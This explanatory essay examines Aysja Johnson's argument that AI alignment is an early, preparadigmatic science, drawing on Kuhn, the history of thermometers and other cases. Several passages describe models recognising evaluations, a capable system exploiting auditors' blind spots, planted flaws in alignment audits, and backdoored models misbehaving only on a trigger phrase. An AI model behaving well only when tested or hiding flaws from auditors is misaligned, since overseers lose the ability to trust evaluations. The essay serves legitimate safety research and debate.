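# Aysja Johnson on why alignment research is hard

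## Johnson's essays and the claim that alignment is a preparadigmatic science

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their makers intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. This is fairly easy with a chess program, because its makers can write down what counts as winning. The makers of a system that writes software or advises patients have no such formula for what they want, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in conditions nobody tested. Some researchers think alignment is also hard because people in the field have not agreed on what they are studying or how to recognise progress. They call such a field *preparadigmatic*, a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The introductory essay *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving the Problem* describes alignment as preparadigmatic, which it defines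 as the early stage of a science, before there is consensus on what the subject is and how to approach it.

Aysja Johnson shares this view. She writes as "aysja" on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about alignment. She is probably also the first author of a psychology paper from New York University. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested people on 40 puzzles from a set of 1,000 that tests abstract reasoning, and found that participants solved 80% of them on average. She has said that she tends to write long works over months or years, and that constant publishing makes writers tidy up their ideas too soon. Searches did not find her essays on why alignment research is hard, or figures for their reception, so the argument below comes from her comments on other people's posts.

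### Kuhn's account of a young science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described the history of a science as a sequence of stages. At first, rival schools compete, each with its own concepts and favourite observations, and each writer has to begin from the foundations. Then one piece of work solves some pressing problems so well that other researchers take it as their model. Their shared theories, methods and model solutions form a *paradigm*, which determines what counts as a problem or an answer. Most research after that is *normal science*, the solving of puzzles within the paradigm. Results that persistently fail to fit the paradigm may in time produce a crisis, which can end with a new paradigm and a new round of normal science.

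One of Kuhn's examples is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were nearly as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction as basic and treated repulsion as a side effect, perhaps a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but had trouble explaining conduction. A third thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, but could not easily explain why charged bodies attract and repel each other. In the 1740s, people who held the fluid view discovered the Leyden jar, which stored charge, while trying to collect the fluid in a glass vessel. Benjamin Franklin explained the jar with a single fluid, in surplus on one surface of the glass and in equal deficit on the other. Electricians who adopted his theory could stop arguing about first principles and do the experiments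 it made worthwhile. The theory did not explain everything, such as why two bodies that both lack fluid repel each other, but electricians could now treat such gaps as puzzles within a shared framework.

### What Johnson says the field lacks

Johnson states her claim in a long comment on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) by Raemon, a regular LessWrong author. Raemon had proposed training people to reason better with a method centred on feedback loops, in which a person tries an idea, learns whether it worked and corrects it. Johnson objected to putting such loops first in alignment research. Her argument has four steps.

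1. In an early science nobody yet knows the right variables or the relations between them, so the main work is to find the right questions.
2. Alignment researchers have no precise and agreed concepts of intelligence, optimisation, agency, deception or situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it).
3. Alignment, to the extent that it is a science, is therefore an early one.
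4. In an early science the demand for clear objectives does harm, because it pushes researchers to replace a confusion they cannot yet put into words with the nearest formal concept.

The last step depends on a view of how new sciences begin. Johnson thinks a researcher at this stage may have to stay confused for years about something too vague to explain to colleagues or funders. Nearly every incentive favours work that is easier to describe, so people stop trying to resolve their confusion and do that work instead.

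In the comment, Johnson uses the phrase "early stage science" and does not mention Kuhn. Her idea overlaps with his but is not quite the same. She also grants that alignment may turn out to be very easy, or that engineering may be enough to solve it. She therefore leaves open whether solving it requires a science, and claims only that anyone who approaches it as a science is near the beginning of one.

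Johnson calls the immaturity of the field too obvious to need a defence. The second step is hard to dispute as a description of the field's vocabulary, but the inference from it to the third is weaker. Kuhn argued that a paradigm can guide research even when scientists disagree about how to interpret it or cannot reduce it to rules. Newton's followers had no agreed account of what gravity was, and some of his critics thought action at a distance absurd, yet mathematicians went on computing orbits by common methods. Biologists still argue over the definition of a species. A science can therefore be mature while some of its central terms are in dispute, though on Kuhn's account it does need a solved problem that others copy. Alignment may well lack such a problem too, but a list of vague terms does not show that it does.

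The difference affects how to judge when the early stage is over. Johnson gives no explicit test, but her complaint implies one about concepts. Researchers would have to mean the same thing by "agency", and the concept would have to be "carving the world correctly" rather than merely being precise. Kuhn's test is about achievement, and a field could pass it before sorting out its concepts.

Raemon did not dispute that alignment is early-stage work, but he and Johnson disagree about what to do about it. He replied that he was trying to find better training for fuzzy, early-stage science, and that people were already drifting towards machine learning projects with clear feedback and neglecting the harder problems.

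### How a field gets its first paradigm

People who accept the label also disagree about what it means for their work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, tells researchers to expect to spend a lot of effort explaining their *frames* (their ideas of which parts of the problem are basic and which tools suit them), their tools, their agenda and their strategy. A physicist who writes about superconductors can assume that readers know why the problem matters and what a solution would look like, but an alignment researcher cannot, because readers arrive with different frames. Wentworth thinks this discussion helps the field as well as the individual, since it spreads ideas and is a necessary step towards a paradigm.

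Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this gets Kuhn wrong. He sees a paradigm as an approach that has proved itself on problems, citing Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by beating their competitors at a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute. In his view, researchers create a paradigm by doing work that impresses people outside their own school, not by sharing frames until everyone settles on a weighted average. Such work shows that at least part of the frame behind it was right. He therefore thinks a researcher should keep using their own frame, and talk to others mainly to learn which problems those people consider important enough to attack with it. He names five clusters of researchers whose opinion should count, including those around Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing pessimist about current methods,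 and David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks. He later conceded that a researcher must first develop a frame far enough to solve something with it.

Johnson does not address this dispute in her comments, but they give reasons to doubt both sides. She reports that showing unfinished work to others almost never helped, because it is so hard to get anyone to absorb enough of the context. That is a reason to doubt how much Wentworth's explaining can achieve. Kwa's advice assumes that the important problems are already known. Johnson's main point is that in an early science they may not be, so the question that founds the field could be one that none of the five clusters would name.

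Kuhn's book partly supports both Wentworth and Kwa. Kuhn observed that before a field has a paradigm, scientists write books that rebuild the subject from the ground up for any interested reader, and that afterwards they write short articles for colleagues. This is the burden Wentworth describes, and it makes Johnson's preference for long works seem less unusual. But the burden is a symptom of the early period, and Kuhn is much closer to Kwa on what ends that period. Franklin prevailed because his theory explained the Leyden jar, which patient exposition could not have done.

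The jar also shows what Kwa's recipe lacks. Electricians of every school could see that the jar needed explaining, because anyone who touched it got the shock. Whether Soares and Bau would agree on a comparable problem in alignment is an open question, though asking them, as Kwa proposes, is an easy way to find out. The jar itself came from experimenters following up an idea particular to one school, that electricity could be bottled, and Johnson could fairly cite this in support of her view.

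Some LessWrong critics distrust the word *preparadigmatic* altogether. They suspect theorists of using it to defend ideas that yield no testable predictions until "takeoff", a rapid rise in the abilities of AI systems, has begun. This suspicion has some force against Johnson. To outsiders, confusion that only the researcher can follow looks much like confusion that will produce nothing, and she offers no test beyond the researcher's own sense that the leads are promising. Kwa's version of the label is harder to use as a defense because it requires solved problems.

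### Which parts of alignment the label fits

A field can have a paradigm and still face a grave unsolved problem, so evidence that alignment is unsolved does not settle whether the field is preparadigmatic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub), an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned and that he is still very worried about future ones. That alone is compatible with normal science. The graph he uses to introduce the subject is more relevant. Drawn by his colleague Chris Olah, it shows how hard the problem might be on a scale that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP question in computer science to impossible. Kuhn thought that researchers in normal science can take for granted that their puzzles have solutions and that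 skill will find them, but alignment researchers who cannot place their problem on Olah's scale have no such assurance.

The variety of alignment research is some evidence that the field is preparadigmatic, though weaker evidence than people sometimes suppose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* surveys some 800 links to help newcomers learn their options and the standing critiques of each. The number of lines of research proves little, since medicine has far more. The need for a guide to rival agendas is stronger evidence, because a newcomer to chemistry would get a textbook instead.

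Alignment may already have a paradigm. In a 2016 post, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist, argued that people might build human-level AI from known techniques, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence, and that researchers should work on aligning this "prosaic" kind of system because nobody would know how to align it. Ten years later, Morgan S (2026) judges in *Prosaic AI alignment* that the post gave rise to a paradigm that is now more or less standard in an increasingly empirical field. If that is right, most alignment researchers share an object of study and a style of work, unlike eighteenth-century electricians before Franklin.

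Still, agreement on where to look is less than a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense. In a 1969 postscript, he allowed that even the schools of an immature science have paradigms of a sort, but said that a mature science has one that makes puzzle-solving possible. To have that kind of paradigm, prosaic alignment would need a model solution. The best candidate is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many laboratories have copied it, as Kuhn would expect of a model solution. But researchers dispute whether it gives a model the intended aims or only teaches it to produce answers that raters like, and it can hardly serve as a model solution while people doubt that it solves the problem.

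Smaller groups may have got further on their own. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, works from what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. This is roughly the idea that a method which reasons from a system's structure should be able to estimate the system's behaviour at least as well as running it on random samples, given the same amount of computing. Winer (2026) describes the hoped-for use in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would track structure as it forms during a model's training, use it to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if it had never done so in testing, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

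Winer reports that the principle produced many concrete technical problems, that progress on them brought philosophical clarity, and that this clarity led to more technical progress. This is recognisably puzzle-solving. It also counts somewhat against Johnson's fourth step, because formal work here seems to have reduced a confusion instead of covering it up. However, Winer is an insider describing a pipeline that does not yet exist. Researchers elsewhere need not agree that such an estimate is the right goal, so a school can have its own normal science while the wider field has none.

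Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the part of alignment research that people most often think is further along. Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, recalls that AI researchers once hoped for a working theory of cognition, failed to get one, and mostly turned to building and training ever larger networks. He sees interpretability as an exception, an important foundation stone that could have a place in some future science of artificial minds, though a foundation stone is much less than a paradigm. One LessWrong commenter, who thinks alignment researchers have made too much of Kuhn and too little of engineering projects such as Apollo, still finds Kuhn's picture more apt for interpretability than for the rest of alignment. The reason is that interpretability researchers can open up a working model and argue about what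 they find, much as the electricians argued over their glass tubes and sparks. Theorists of agency, who supplied several of the words on Johnson's list, had no artificial agents to study until recently, and on this view their subject was less advanced than the study of electricity before Franklin.

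## Weak feedback and the difficulty of measuring the right thing

Interpretability researchers can examine a model's internals, but this helps only if they learn something about safety. An experiment can fail to teach them this in two ways. It may give *weak feedback*, meaning that the result fits several explanations and researchers can't tell whether their idea worked. Or it may produce a clear number that is a bad *proxy* because it depends on something other than what they care about. Johnson complains of both problems, often in the same comment. They need to be distinguished because fixing weak feedback can leave a bad proxy in place.

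### Results that settle nothing

Johnson's examples of weak feedback come from a 2025 comment on Anthropic, whose strategy relied on pausing if its models became too dangerous. She doubts that the company could tell when to pause. She points out that a model that writes a program with a security hole may have done so deliberately or by mistake. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it may be able to do so every time, or it may have been lucky. If it fails, the testers may just have worded the prompt badly.

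Luck and wording are ordinary experimental noise, so testers can estimate a success rate by running the task five hundred times with varied prompts. Repetition helps much less with the security hole, because a model that leaves the same hole in a hundred programs may be sabotaging them or may have picked up a bad habit from its training data. Testers could check whether the holes appear mainly where they would serve some aim, but they would need an idea of what aims a model might have and how an intention would show in its behaviour. Johnson's complaint that the field lacks agreed concepts therefore matters for interpreting the security hole, but not for estimating a noisy success rate.

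When the evidence is ambiguous, Johnson expects the intuitions of Anthropic's employees to decide. She distrusts those intuitions because the employees, including those who assess the risks, hold equity in the company, and a pause of months or years could ruin the company. She also cites a clause in Anthropic's policy at the time under which it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic has misjudged a test, but it explains why she thinks ambiguous results are dangerous as well as unhelpful, since people who want a particular answer can find it in them.

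Mathematics is at the other extreme. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that it was in Lean by the next day. Lean is a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. It rejects a bad step regardless of the author's reputation or how much a company wants the result. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture itself and not an easier version, but a specialist can do that by reading the statement and its definitions, without following the proof.

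No program does this for alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that judging a future system's safety involves tasks that are hard to check, which is a problem for plans to hand alignment research over to AI. These judgements are hard to check because a claim of safety covers situations that have not arisen yet, including ones in which the system is more capable, or has more power, than it had during any test. Researchers can support the claim with experiments, but somebody has to argue that the experiments resemble those situations, and no experiment available beforehand can fully confirm that argument. Waiting to see what happens is also a kind of check, but if the system is dangerous, the answer may come too late to be useful.

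It is also harder to check a claim that an analysis has no flaws than a claim that it has a particular flaw. In the discussion under Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader describes asking an AI system whether an analysis is missing some key idea. If the system names one, the reader can usually verify that it is missing, but if the system reports that the analysis looks good, there is nothing to verify. By contrast, when the proof assistant Lean reports no errors, the proof is complete.

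Johnson disagreed with some critics who conclude that research without tight feedback is hopeless. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) wrote about the mathematical study of what agents are, and admitted that he found it hard even to think how experiments would bear on his work. One commenter answered that attempts at great science almost always fail when researchers do not bind themselves to feedback loops. Johnson listed ideas that came from first-principles thinking, among them Turing machines, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material was an aperiodic crystal. She added that most experiments come to nothing too, so a high failure rate does not count against theory in particular.

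Her point about failure rates is fair, but the list supports her argument less than she needs. Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, could prove their main results. Schrödinger published his prediction in 1944, and within a decade biologists could check it against the structure of DNA. These thinkers worked without constant experiment, but they or their successors had some way to find out whether they were right. Alignment theorists can also prove theorems, but they mostly lack a way to find out whether a theorem about idealised agents applies to the systems that companies will build.

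### Numbers that may track the wrong thing

One way to avoid ambiguous results is to set a numerical threshold in advance. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, one of its thresholds for knowledge of biological weapons was whether the model could match or beat experts on more than 80% of a set of questions, which came to 27 out of 33. Johnson thought this seemed good, and asked why the company's safety policy did not contain such thresholds too. The threshold makes it clear whether a model has passed, but it does not establish whether a model that passes could really help somebody make a weapon.

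Johnson expresses this kind of doubt most strongly in a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). In an alignment audit, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, researchers can score the auditors and try to raise the score. Johnson replies that researchers must be sure "the number going up is in fact tracking the real thing". Even if auditors found the planted flaw every time, she would hesitate to conclude that a new model that passed their audit was aligned.

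Her first reason is that planted flaws may differ from those that arise on their own in training. Elsewhere she quotes a warning from the researchers who ran one such audit that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams that could search the training data. The planted behaviour depended on invented facts, which a small part of that data stated outright. She also doubts some of the auditors' tools. Many interpretability researchers break a model's internal activity into "features", patterns that seem to correspond to concepts, but a dangerous line of thought might take some other computational form that these tools miss. Finally, a capable system might work against its auditors and exploit their blind spots. This worry applies only to a system with something to hide and the skill to hide it, but audits are largely meant to catch such systems.

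### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Scientists have faced a bad-proxy problem before, when they had no independent way of knowing the quantity they wanted to measure. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes one case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instrument makers marked the level of the liquid in a glass tube at water's freezing and boiling points, then divided the distance into 100 equal parts. The mark at 50 is halfway in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. Checking this means comparing the liquid's volume with its temperature at several points, which requires a thermometer that already works.

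A scientist may want to know a quantity *X*, such as temperature, but be able to observe only *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. To infer *X* from *Y*, the scientist needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). But testing a proposed *f* requires pairs of values for *X* and *Y*, and nobody has the values of *X*.

The choice of liquid made a large difference. Chang gives figures from an 1836 French textbook for thermometers that agree at 0 and 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. Water is easy to rule out because it contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, so the reading on a water thermometer at first falls as the temperature rises. There is no similar oddity that would help in choosing between mercury and alcohol.

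In the eighteenth century, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer liquid was best by mixing water. Equal amounts at freezing and boiling point should give a mixture halfway between, so the best liquid would be the one whose reading came closest to 50, which was mercury. But the method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Critics had no reason to accept that, and testing it would again require a reliable thermometer.

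In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing whether thermometers agreed with each other, without trying to show that any fluid expands evenly. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so two good instruments of the same type must agree when they are in the same bath. Mercury thermometers failed this test. Those made from different kinds of glass agreed fairly well between the fixed points but differed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, so each reading reflects both. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when Regnault varied the density of the air. Air expands so much more than mercury that the expansion of the glass matters less.

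Regnault's test can rule out a type of instrument, but it cannot show that the types that pass are accurate. Clocks of the same make could all lose exactly an hour a day and still agree perfectly with one another.

### Tests that models recognise

AI evaluators face a similar circular problem. To show that a score tracks alignment, they would need some models whose alignment they already knew by other means. Experimenters can make a few by planting flaws in models, which gives them known answers, rather like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. But thermometers that agreed at both points could still differ by 24 degrees in between, so success on planted flaws is weak evidence of how well a method will do on natural ones.

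Evaluators can, however, borrow Regnault's test by building several versions of one evaluation that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and checking whether a model gets the same score on each. If the scores differ, they partly reflect the evaluation itself, as the mercury reading partly reflected the glass.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked leading models of the time to tell them apart. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the judge always rates a test as more test-like than a real case. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple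 human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. The models were also far better than chance at identifying what an evaluation was testing for.

The study measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked outright. It does not show that a model would raise the question unprompted, or that it would behave better if it suspected a test. But it does show that the information is there for a model to use, and there is little reason to expect later, more capable models to be worse at using it. This also limits what evaluators can learn from Regnault's method. If every version of an evaluation is recognisable as a test, a model that behaves well only when tested will score well on all of them, and an evaluator may take the agreement between scores as a sign of reliability. The method needs at least some versions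 that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

### Measuring before understanding

The history of the thermometer can also be used to argue against Johnson, because scientists improved the instrument for more than a century without a settled theory of heat. When Regnault did his experiments, physicists still disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. De Luc and others found that even the boiling point of water, which was used as a fixed point, varied, and that with care they could heat water well past its usual boiling point. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead, which gave steadier results, and its members could see that this worked without knowing what heat was.

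Chang calls the general process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People first judged heat by touch, and trusted thermometers because they mostly agreed with touch. Later they trusted thermometers over touch, for example when the same lukewarm water felt cold to a hand that had been in hot water and warm to one that had been in ice. On this view, evaluators should keep testing models and fix the tests as faults appear.

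The history of thermometers weakens Johnson's stronger claim that the problem of measuring the wrong thing will persist until researchers have a solid understanding of how neural networks work. A solid understanding of heat came after decent thermometers, and partly because of them. This history doesn't undermine her more modest advice that an audit can be informative as long as the people running it remember that they may not be measuring what they think.

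A case from biology shows why the advice is worth taking. The reader who raised the problem of missing ideas in a comment on Carlsmith's essay wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb small neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader thinks the shorter figure came from timing how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells, on the assumption that it disappears mainly because cells reabsorb it. In the reader's view, it mostly drifts out of the gap, so the 1-millisecond figure measures the drifting.

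More measurements of the same kind would not have exposed this mistake. The first method gives about 1 millisecond every time, so it would pass Regnault's test. Someone who never questioned assumptions might try a dozen other methods, find that most of them gave 10 milliseconds, and conclude that biology is messy and results depend on the method. To do better, somebody has to ask what the first method measures. Carlsmith answered that experiments could plausibly test an explanation of the discrepancy once somebody had proposed it. Measurement also helped, since nobody would have noticed the discrepancy without a second method.

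The second method was useful because it worked differently from the first. Agreement between different kinds of instruments over a wide range of conditions is better evidence than agreement between copies of one instrument, because different kinds are less likely to share a mistaken assumption. Alignment researchers have at least two different methods, testing a model's behaviour and examining its internals. If the two disagreed about the same model, researchers would know that at least one was wrong, but not which.

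Iteration also takes time. Daniel Fahrenheit was making mercury thermometers in the 1710s and Regnault published his comparisons in 1847, so instrument makers had several generations to correct thermometers that had misled them. In another 2025 comment, Johnson noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to think that models far smarter than any living person might exist as early as the following year. She asked how, if alignment tests had a substantial chance of missing the problem altogether, that chance would fall to almost nothing in what might be only a few months. The forecast was too early or at least too precise to rely on, but her question does not depend on the date.

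## What past discoveries suggest about experiments on current models

Johnson distrusts tidy experiments partly because of her reading of the history of science. In her comments as aysja, she returns most often to Charles Darwin. When he joined the survey ship *Beagle* in 1831, he assumed, like nearly every naturalist, that species were created separately and never changed. He wasn't asking how species change, so in her view no feedback loop could have led him to the answer. He came to the question through five years of looking at rocks, fossils and animals, during which he noticed that animals differed slightly from one stretch of a continent to the next.

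Darwin then needed about a year and a half to find the answer. Johnson says Darwin soon saw that breeders change animals by selecting which ones reproduce, but not how nature, which has no intentions, could also select. He read, took notes and talked to breeders, and an outsider would have seen little progress until he read Thomas Malthus on population. Johnson uses this example to argue against a guide to theoretical alignment research that advises people to look for concrete units of progress within days or weeks.

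Johnson says the solution came to Darwin in a carriage shortly after he read Malthus in 1838, but in his autobiography Darwin places the ride years later and connects it with a different problem, why related species diverge. He also had more feedback than she describes. In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told him that mockingbirds from different Galápagos islands belonged to distinct species, which helped persuade him that species change. But Darwin had not collected the birds to test that idea, so Johnson is still right about where his question came from.

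Her other cases also favour exploration. Michael Faraday did many of his experiments on electricity because they seemed interesting or fun, and he gave a lecture series on candles. Johnson suggests that youthful tinkering with ciphers and a barbed-wire telegraph may have helped Charles Babbage and Claude Shannon in their later work on computers and information theory. She also points out that some books that founded a field, including Darwin's on evolution and Sadi Carnot's on heat engines, contain almost no mathematics, and concludes that formal precision usually comes late.

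All these people succeeded, and nobody remembers the theorists who failed. Johnson also answers that failure rates leave out the value of the successes, which she thinks account for a very large share of scientific progress. That is a reason for society to fund some long shots, though it doesn't show that one will succeed in time to solve a particular problem.

Adam Scholl, whose views are similar to Johnson's, challenged a researcher who favours immediate feedback from current deep learning systems. Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work in terms of immediate feedback, and asked whether the researcher's fellowship programme would admit them. Elsewhere he conceded that Faraday is evidence against his view, because Faraday had both excellent feedback and excellent taste in questions.

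### Why Johnson doubts that experiments will lead to theory

Johnson does not object to experiments as such. In a comment on Anthropic's strategy, she reconstructs the company's reasoning in four steps.

1. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will probably lead to AI with general, human-level abilities.
2. Nobody really understands these networks.
3. Without a theory, the best way to learn about them, and perhaps to reach a theory, is to experiment on them.
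4. The experiments should use current models, because future systems will probably share some of their behaviour.

She accepts the first three steps and questions the fourth. Some behaviour may appear only in large models, but she had never seen a list of such behaviour that explained why it matters enough to justify the risks of working on those models.

She is more pessimistic in a reply to Thomas Kwa. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023) describes his year working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kwa reported that neuroscientists expect more from a scanner that could measure individual neurons than from a theoretical breakthrough, and added that interpretability researchers already have the equivalent of such a scanner. Johnson, who studied neuroscience, drew the opposite lesson from that field. She argued that researchers can't record everything,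 so they need at least a rough theory to choose well what to measure. She had once tried to find out to what extent the human cortex uses the same algorithm throughout. The literature on the cortex's structure was enormous but almost useless to her, because nobody knew how the structure related to the computation.

She also argues that having the right data does not guarantee finding the right concept. Kwa had said that physicists could easily have discovered relativity if they had seen evidence such as the clocks on GPS satellites drifting. After Johnson objected, he tentatively agreed with her. The clocks would have made the Lorentz transformations obvious, he wrote, but Hendrik Lorentz worked out those equations between 1892 and 1904, and it still took Albert Einstein to develop the theory. This is good evidence that a field can have the equations and lack the idea, although the gap was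 short in this case, since Einstein published in 1905, a year after Lorentz's final version.

Johnson treats experimenting on a poorly understood system as a reasonable route to a theory in one comment, but calls collecting data without a theory nearly hopeless in another. These views are hard to reconcile. The best way to make them consistent is to distinguish pursuing an odd effect, as Faraday did, from compiling ever larger tables of data. Her doubt then applies mainly to broad surveys of what models do.

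Neuroscience itself has a success of the first sort. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid. With adjustments, the equations work for many other animals. Hodgkin and Huxley used the squid because its fibre is thick enough to hold an electrode. That choice gives some support to Johnson's question about why alignment experiments need the largest models.

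Kwa also cited a remark by David Bau that first-principles thinkers had failed to explain heredity and that X-ray data had then revealed the structure of DNA. Johnson answered with Schrödinger's argument that a hereditary molecule must be an aperiodic crystal, which is stable like other crystals but does not repeat one pattern indefinitely, since a repeating pattern would carry little information. Kwa accepted that James Watson and Francis Crick had known where to look because of such ideas. A reader of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* objected that DNA in cells is not crystalline. This is true, but Schrödinger used the word loosely, for a structure held in place by strong chemical bonds. It is more damaging to Johnson's case that Schrödinger relied on a model of the gene by Max Delbrück, who had used measurements of how X-rays cause mutations, because this means the theory that guided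 later experiments was itself based on earlier ones.

Kwa ended up between the two positions. He thinks work on basic confusions is most useful early in a field, and that physics and biology have passed that stage. He expects experiment and engineering to produce a cure for cancer, since cancer has many different mechanisms and probably no unified theory. He finds AI puzzling because researchers are still confused about agency, as in a young science, while engineers build impressive systems without much theory. He thinks alignment will need theory even if building the systems does not, but says nobody knows whether intelligence is simple enough to have a theory. Johnson senses "deep principles" when she looks at intelligent beings, and admits that this is a hunch.

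### Carnot and the steam engine

Steam engines are one of Johnson's examples of technology that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine to pump water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a design that used much less fuel in 1769. Carnot published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824, when engines had been in use for more than a century. He remarked that people were still trying to improve them almost by chance.

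Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat, whatever its design. He ignored friction, leaks and the peculiarities of steam, and imagined an engine that takes in heat from a hot body and gives it up to a cold one. It can also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If another engine could get more work from the same heat, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine in reverse and put all the heat back, and the rest would be left over. The two engines together would produce work forever and use up nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

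In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*c/*T*h

where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies in kelvins. With steam at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 293 K (20 °C), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Even a perfect engine would lose the other 79%. Better pistons cannot raise the limit, but hotter steam can. At 453 K it is about 35%.

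The steam engine supports Johnson's argument because engineers could hardly have found the limit on its efficiency by tuning. Watt's engines turned only a few percent of the heat in their coal into work, so he never came near the limit. Carnot had to ignore most of the details engineers worked on to see that a limit existed.

But Carnot also needed engines to think about, and he probably wouldn't have come to his question without them. Watt had given his engine a separate condenser, which made it easier to see that an engine needs a cold part as well as a hot one. Engineers in Carnot's time were also trying to explain why some high-pressure engines used so little coal.

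Carnot's theory also contained a serious mistake. It treated heat as a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel, but an engine turns some of the heat into work. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected the argument around 1850, and its main conclusion survived. Johnson advises researchers to state an idea only when it clearly divides the world correctly. Carnot's idea of heat did not, and physics would have lost a good deal if he had waited for one that did.

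Alignment researchers want a theory mainly for safety, and there steam is a less encouraging precedent for theorists. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and Carnot's limit does not help anyone predict when a boiler will burst. Engineers made boilers safer through strength tests, better valves, inspections and eventually common codes for building them, and they learned much of this from the explosions.

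### The Apollo comparison

The history of discovery may be the wrong guide to alignment research. The LessWrong commenter who would rather look to engineering projects such as Apollo than to Kuhn points out that scientists who want to discover something may disagree about what progress means. He thinks people in AI safety agree much more about the goal, because they want a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity.

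Apollo's engineers solved hard problems without a full theory. The Saturn V rocket's F-1 engines had violent pressure waves in their burning fuel, which nobody could predict well from first principles. Engineers set off small explosive charges in running engines, watched whether the waves died down, and kept changing the plate that sprayed in the fuel until they did. In the final design, the waves died down within about a tenth of a second.

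The Apollo engineers had a kind of feedback that alignment lacks. They could create the danger on purpose, at full scale on a test stand, and see the result clearly. They could also use Newton's mechanics to calculate how much thrust they needed and where the Moon would be. "Good for humanity" is a much less definite target than the Moon. Apollo is therefore a good model only for the parts of alignment where researchers can provoke a failure and recognise it.

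### A surprising result and its explanations

One experiment on a then-current model provoked a failure by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions chosen beforehand, the figure was about 6%.

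The controls are the most informative part of the study. A model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did a model trained on the same insecure code with the requests rewritten to say that the user needed it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which apparently depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and these models were misaligned almost only when the phrase was present. An evaluator who did not know the phrase could easily have missed the misalignment.

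The surprising result came with only a hint of an explanation, but other researchers soon added to it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern that became more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, the pattern responded strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made the bad answers rarer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the misalignment. The rough explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and the insecure code pushes it towards a bad one.

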